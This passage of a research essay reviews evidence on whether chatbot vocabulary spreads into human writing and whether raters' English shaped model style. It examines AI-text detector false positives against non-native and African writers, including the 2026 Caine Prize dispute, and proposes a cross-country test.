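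That study didn't test how participants wrote afterwards without suggestions, so it can't show whether their own style changed. A randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* suggests that the effect depends on how people use the model. Essays by heavy users formed a tight cluster, separate from essays people wrote alone, while essays by participants who only sought advice or information remained closer to human writing. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the two kinds of user may have differed from the start.

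The longest follow-up concerns ideas rather than wording. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those who used ChatGPT were more creative over five days, but had no advantage when they worked without it on the seventh day and after 30 days. Their ideas still remained more alike. A 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, likewise reports that "homogeneity keeps climbing" without the tool. No comparable test of vocabulary appears to exist yet. In such a test, people would write with a chatbot for several weeks, then write and speak without it a month later.

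### What the spread can reveal about raters

Podcast guests could pick up a word like "boast" from ChatGPT just as easily whether the model learned to favour it from pretraining text or from raters' rewards. Anderson and colleagues mention training on human feedback as a possible origin of the words they studied, but they can't test this with podcast data.

Some of the same data are relevant to the theory that the style came from English in the Global South. Holzwarth and colleagues measured how many papers from 2022, before chatbots could have influenced them, contained at least one of 251 words associated with models. The share was 92 percent for countries where most people speak English natively and 79 percent for the rest of the world. It was 93 percent for the United States and 86 percent for India. If the vocabulary were typical of places where people learn English mainly at school,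 those places should have the higher share. However, the researchers give no figures for Nigeria or Kenya, and the list includes many ordinary words. Longer papers are also more likely to contain at least one word from the list.

By 2025, the two shares had risen to 96 and 95 percent, so the difference had almost disappeared. Juzek also found that the model overused verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. The regional English of one group of raters wouldn't obviously produce this, although a preference learned in English might carry over into a model's other languages.

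The spread also makes new experiments on raters harder to interpret, because a rater in Lagos or Chicago who prefers "crucial" today may have picked up that preference from chatbots. Choices, writing and speech recorded before November 2022 are better evidence of what raters liked when they trained the first chatbots.

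## Human writers mistaken for machines

If raters passed their English on to chatbots, writers from the same communities should be accused more often than others of using AI, because their natural prose would resemble a chatbot's. Several African writers have faced such accusations, most prominently the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize. But no published study appears to compare how often AI detectors wrongly flag writers from countries with many raters and from countries with few. Without that comparison, the accusations fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the writers and the models learned from the same formal English.

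### A Kenyan education

After working for days on a proposal, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' was told it sounded like ChatGPT and needed "a more human touch". In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (2025), he accepts the resemblance. He likes balanced sentences, dashes and transitional phrases, and says words such as "furthermore" and "moreover" are ordinary in Kenyan classrooms and offices.

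Olang' traces these habits to the composition paper of the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, a 40-minute exam that helped decide which high school a child could attend. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb, display a wide vocabulary and return to the proverb at the end. Pupils filled exercise books with "wow words" and wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked" in their compositions. Teachers also read the best essays from earlier years aloud as models. According to Olang', the style descends from the English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters, and it remained a sign of education and class after independence.

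A model could have picked up similar habits even if no Kenyan had ever rated a chatbot's answers, because pretraining text contains a lot of formal English, including older British prose of the kind that shaped Kenyan schooling. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* describes the same British influence in Nigeria and Ghana.

The two explanations predict different patterns of mistakes. If schooling is the cause, readers and detectors should mistake Jamaicans for chatbots about as often as Kenyans, although Jamaica isn't known for supplying raters. If raters are the cause, Kenyans should be mistaken for chatbots more often than Jamaicans. So should Filipinos, many of whom have worked as raters but whose schools follow an American tradition.

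### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, had flagged all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara also wrote that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot". Kundizeza denied using AI.

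The prize's organisers spent a month investigating. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), they interviewed the people involved, examined drafts and timestamps, and established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours. On November 11 they announced that the award would stand, and Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reported that the review had found "no evidence" of generative AI use. According to Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026), publishers who submit stories and shortlisted writers will now have to declare any use of AI. The Atlantic was still defending its article when NPR covered the case on December 5.

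The magazine's main argument is that Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors, rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This counts against the idea that Pangram generally mistakes African fiction for AI, but 25 stories are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one such story in ten would rate all 25 as human about 7 percent of the time. Most of the earlier winners also wrote before ChatGPT existed, whereas a writer in 2026 may have picked up some of ChatGPT's wording from other people's prose.

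Kundizeza argues that AI is biased against Africans who write about their own lives. In an interview for Mutsaka's *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he called for responsible use of the technology. He also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work were suspicious, because writers change styles and can improve a great deal in five years. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, called the bias racism and said it had always existed in publishing. NPR also asked who decides which texts to check. A detector with equal error rates for everyone would still harm Black authors more if people used it mostly on their work.

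The organisers had more direct evidence of authorship than Pangram because they examined how Kundizeza had produced the story, while Pangram analysed only the finished text. But the case provides little evidence about raters. If Pangram was wrong, it was wrong about only one story, and Zimbabwe isn't known as a major source of raters.

The other literary disputes of 2026 don't match where raters work either. Jamir Nazir, who won a Commonwealth short story prize and was also cleared by a review, is from Trinidad. Ilo recounts in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* that one of Nazir's early accusers was a Nigerian critic, so people who suspect writers from former British colonies sometimes come from one themselves. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian author who denied using AI, lost his place on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, but that award is for writing in French, so raters' English is hardly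 relevant.

### Why early detectors flagged English learners

NPR's report also mentions a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the TOEFL writers were Chinese students and that one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of their essays.

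The cause appears to have been perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds a text to predict. Many early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to write predictably. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, supports this with an experiment. The detectors flagged fewer of the learners' essays after ChatGPT replaced the learners' words with more native-sounding ones, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

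This is almost the opposite of Olang's complaint. The detectors penalised plain wording, so phrases like "strode purposefully" should have protected a writer. Results for TOEFL candidates also don't necessarily apply to Olang' and Kundizeza, who aren't learners with a small vocabulary and come from countries where English is a language of school and government. The study gives the rater theory no particular support either, because China isn't known for supplying the raters behind early English chatbots.

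### Current detectors

Open detectors still make many mistakes, but their error rates vary widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service. The table shows how often six of the detectors flagged the originals and the versions edited by native speakers. It covers documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written.

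| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Polished, standard English made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to classify a text as AI-written and MAGE less likely to, so detectors don't all rely on the same signs of AI prose. The study also had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't distinguish a detector that is biased against non-native authors from a useless one that flags everyone.

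How often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing depends heavily on its threshold, the score at which it labels a text AI-generated. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces figures for a detector called GLTR, which flagged 100 percent of human texts at a low threshold and 0.05 percent at a high one. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the threshold is known and the detector still catches AI text at that threshold.

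Pangram reports much lower rates. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (2025), by the company's Bradley Emi, gives a false-positive rate of 0.032 percent on 25,021 texts by English learners, or about eight texts, compared with 0.01 percent for human writing in general. None of the 91 TOEFL essays was among those wrongly flagged. Emi also quotes Turnitin's rates for texts of at least 300 words, which were 1.4 percent for learners and 1.3 percent for other writers. These are the companies' own figures, but outside opinion has also become more favorable. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth withdrew an earlier criticism after consulting independent computer scientists and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, but still distrusts companies' error rates as a guide to real use.

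The gap for learners hasn't disappeared everywhere. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which learners' essays were more likely to be labelled AI across sixteen systems. The paper also criticises research on detectors for considering only unfairness related to who the writers are. The conditions of writing could matter too, since the same person's timed exam essay and revised article may differ.

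Even a low error rate produces some false accusations once people check enough writing. With a false positive rate of 0.032 percent, Pangram would wrongly flag about three in every 10,000 human-written stories. But that rate comes from learners' writing, and there appears to be no comparable figure for African literary fiction.

### Tests on varieties of English

No current detector appears to have a published false-positive rate specifically for Kenyan, Nigerian or Indian English. The closest test of regional and ethnic varieties, *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), ran four open detectors on Singaporean, African American and standard American English.

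The results are hard to interpret. Part of the paper's discussion implies that "recall" means the share of human texts that a detector recognised as human. If so, RADAR wrongly flagged 75 percent of the Singaporean texts, 48 percent of the African American ones and 28 percent of the standard American ones, while ZipPy, another detector, flagged only 1 or 2 percent of each. But RADAR's published precision and recall can't both be right. The dataset pairs every human text with one AI version, and both figures could be true only if RADAR had misclassified more texts of one kind than the dataset contains.

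The samples are also the wrong kind of writing for this question. Basu and colleagues used informal material such as tweets and messages, but the rater theory predicts that formal prose will be mistaken for machine writing. Formal Nigerian writing, such as a lawyer's letter, may resemble a chatbot's answer even if Nigerian text messages don't.

Li and Wan used more suitable texts, 5,138 essays from ICNALE, a collection of English writing by Asian students. They compared places where English is a foreign language, places where it is a second language, and native speakers. Most detectors' accuracy differed between these groups. Binoculars, for example, was about 95 percent accurate for the foreign-language group, 93 percent for the second-language group and 90 percent for native speakers. But these figures combine human essays with AI essays written to imitate each group, and there were twelve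 AI essays for every human one, so they mostly measure how well detectors catch the imitations rather than how often they mistake students' essays for AI writing.

*DIA-HARM* (2026) tests disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects, including African ones. Researchers could test detectors of AI text in a similar way, but real writing by Kenyans or Indians would be better evidence than the paper's dialect samples, which it creates by applying grammatical rules to existing texts.

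### What human readers notice

Olang's accuser was a person, and some people are very good at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had readers judge 300 non-fiction articles, some by people and some by GPT-4o, Claude or o1. The majority vote of five readers who often wrote with chatbots was wrong about only one article. These readers did better than most of the detectors tested, even when the researchers had paraphrased AI text to disguise it.

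These readers relied heavily on "AI vocabulary", but they also considered formality, originality and clarity. Vocabulary and formality could count against someone with Olang's schooling, while originality might save an essay that would fail a check for suspicious words alone. The experiment compared models and methods of disguise, not varieties of English, so it doesn't show how the same five people would judge formal Kenyan prose. A majority vote also hides individual mistakes, which matter because an editor or client usually judges alone. Participants in a Japanese web survey cited by *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* did far worse, correctly identifying human text only 31.5 percent of the time.

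People can also sound like a chatbot without having any connection to the people who trained it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that both AI detectors and human readers mistake autistic people's writing for AI output. Autistic people don't come from one region and aren't known to have done an unusually large share of the preference rating.

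### The missing comparison

A proper test would run AI detectors on formal writing from before ChatGPT's release by people of similar education in several countries. These would include Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which are known for data work, and countries such as Jamaica and New Zealand, which aren't. The International Corpus of English has sections for all five. If detectors flagged the Kenyan, Nigerian and Filipino texts more often than the others, that would support the rater theory. If they flagged Kenyan and Jamaican texts equally often, and both more often than Filipino texts, a shared British school tradition would be the better explanation.

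To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a false-positive rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent, such a test would need about 1,100 texts from each country. With a detector as accurate as Pangram reports its own to be, distinguishing 0.03 percent from 0.06 percent would take nearly 80,000 from each. Comparing the detectors' underlying scores would be more practical, because these can differ between countries even when no text crosses the threshold for being flagged as machine-written.

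A detector's training could still hide a real resemblance between Kenyan writing and ChatGPT's. Emi explains that Pangram searches for the human texts that look most like AI and trains on them, so it can learn to classify Kenyan essays as human even when many readers would mistake them for ChatGPT's. Researchers should therefore also measure directly how closely each country's writing resembles a chatbot's, and compare the chatbot with its base model. If the base model already resembled Kenyan prose as closely as the finished chatbot did, raters could not have caused the resemblance.
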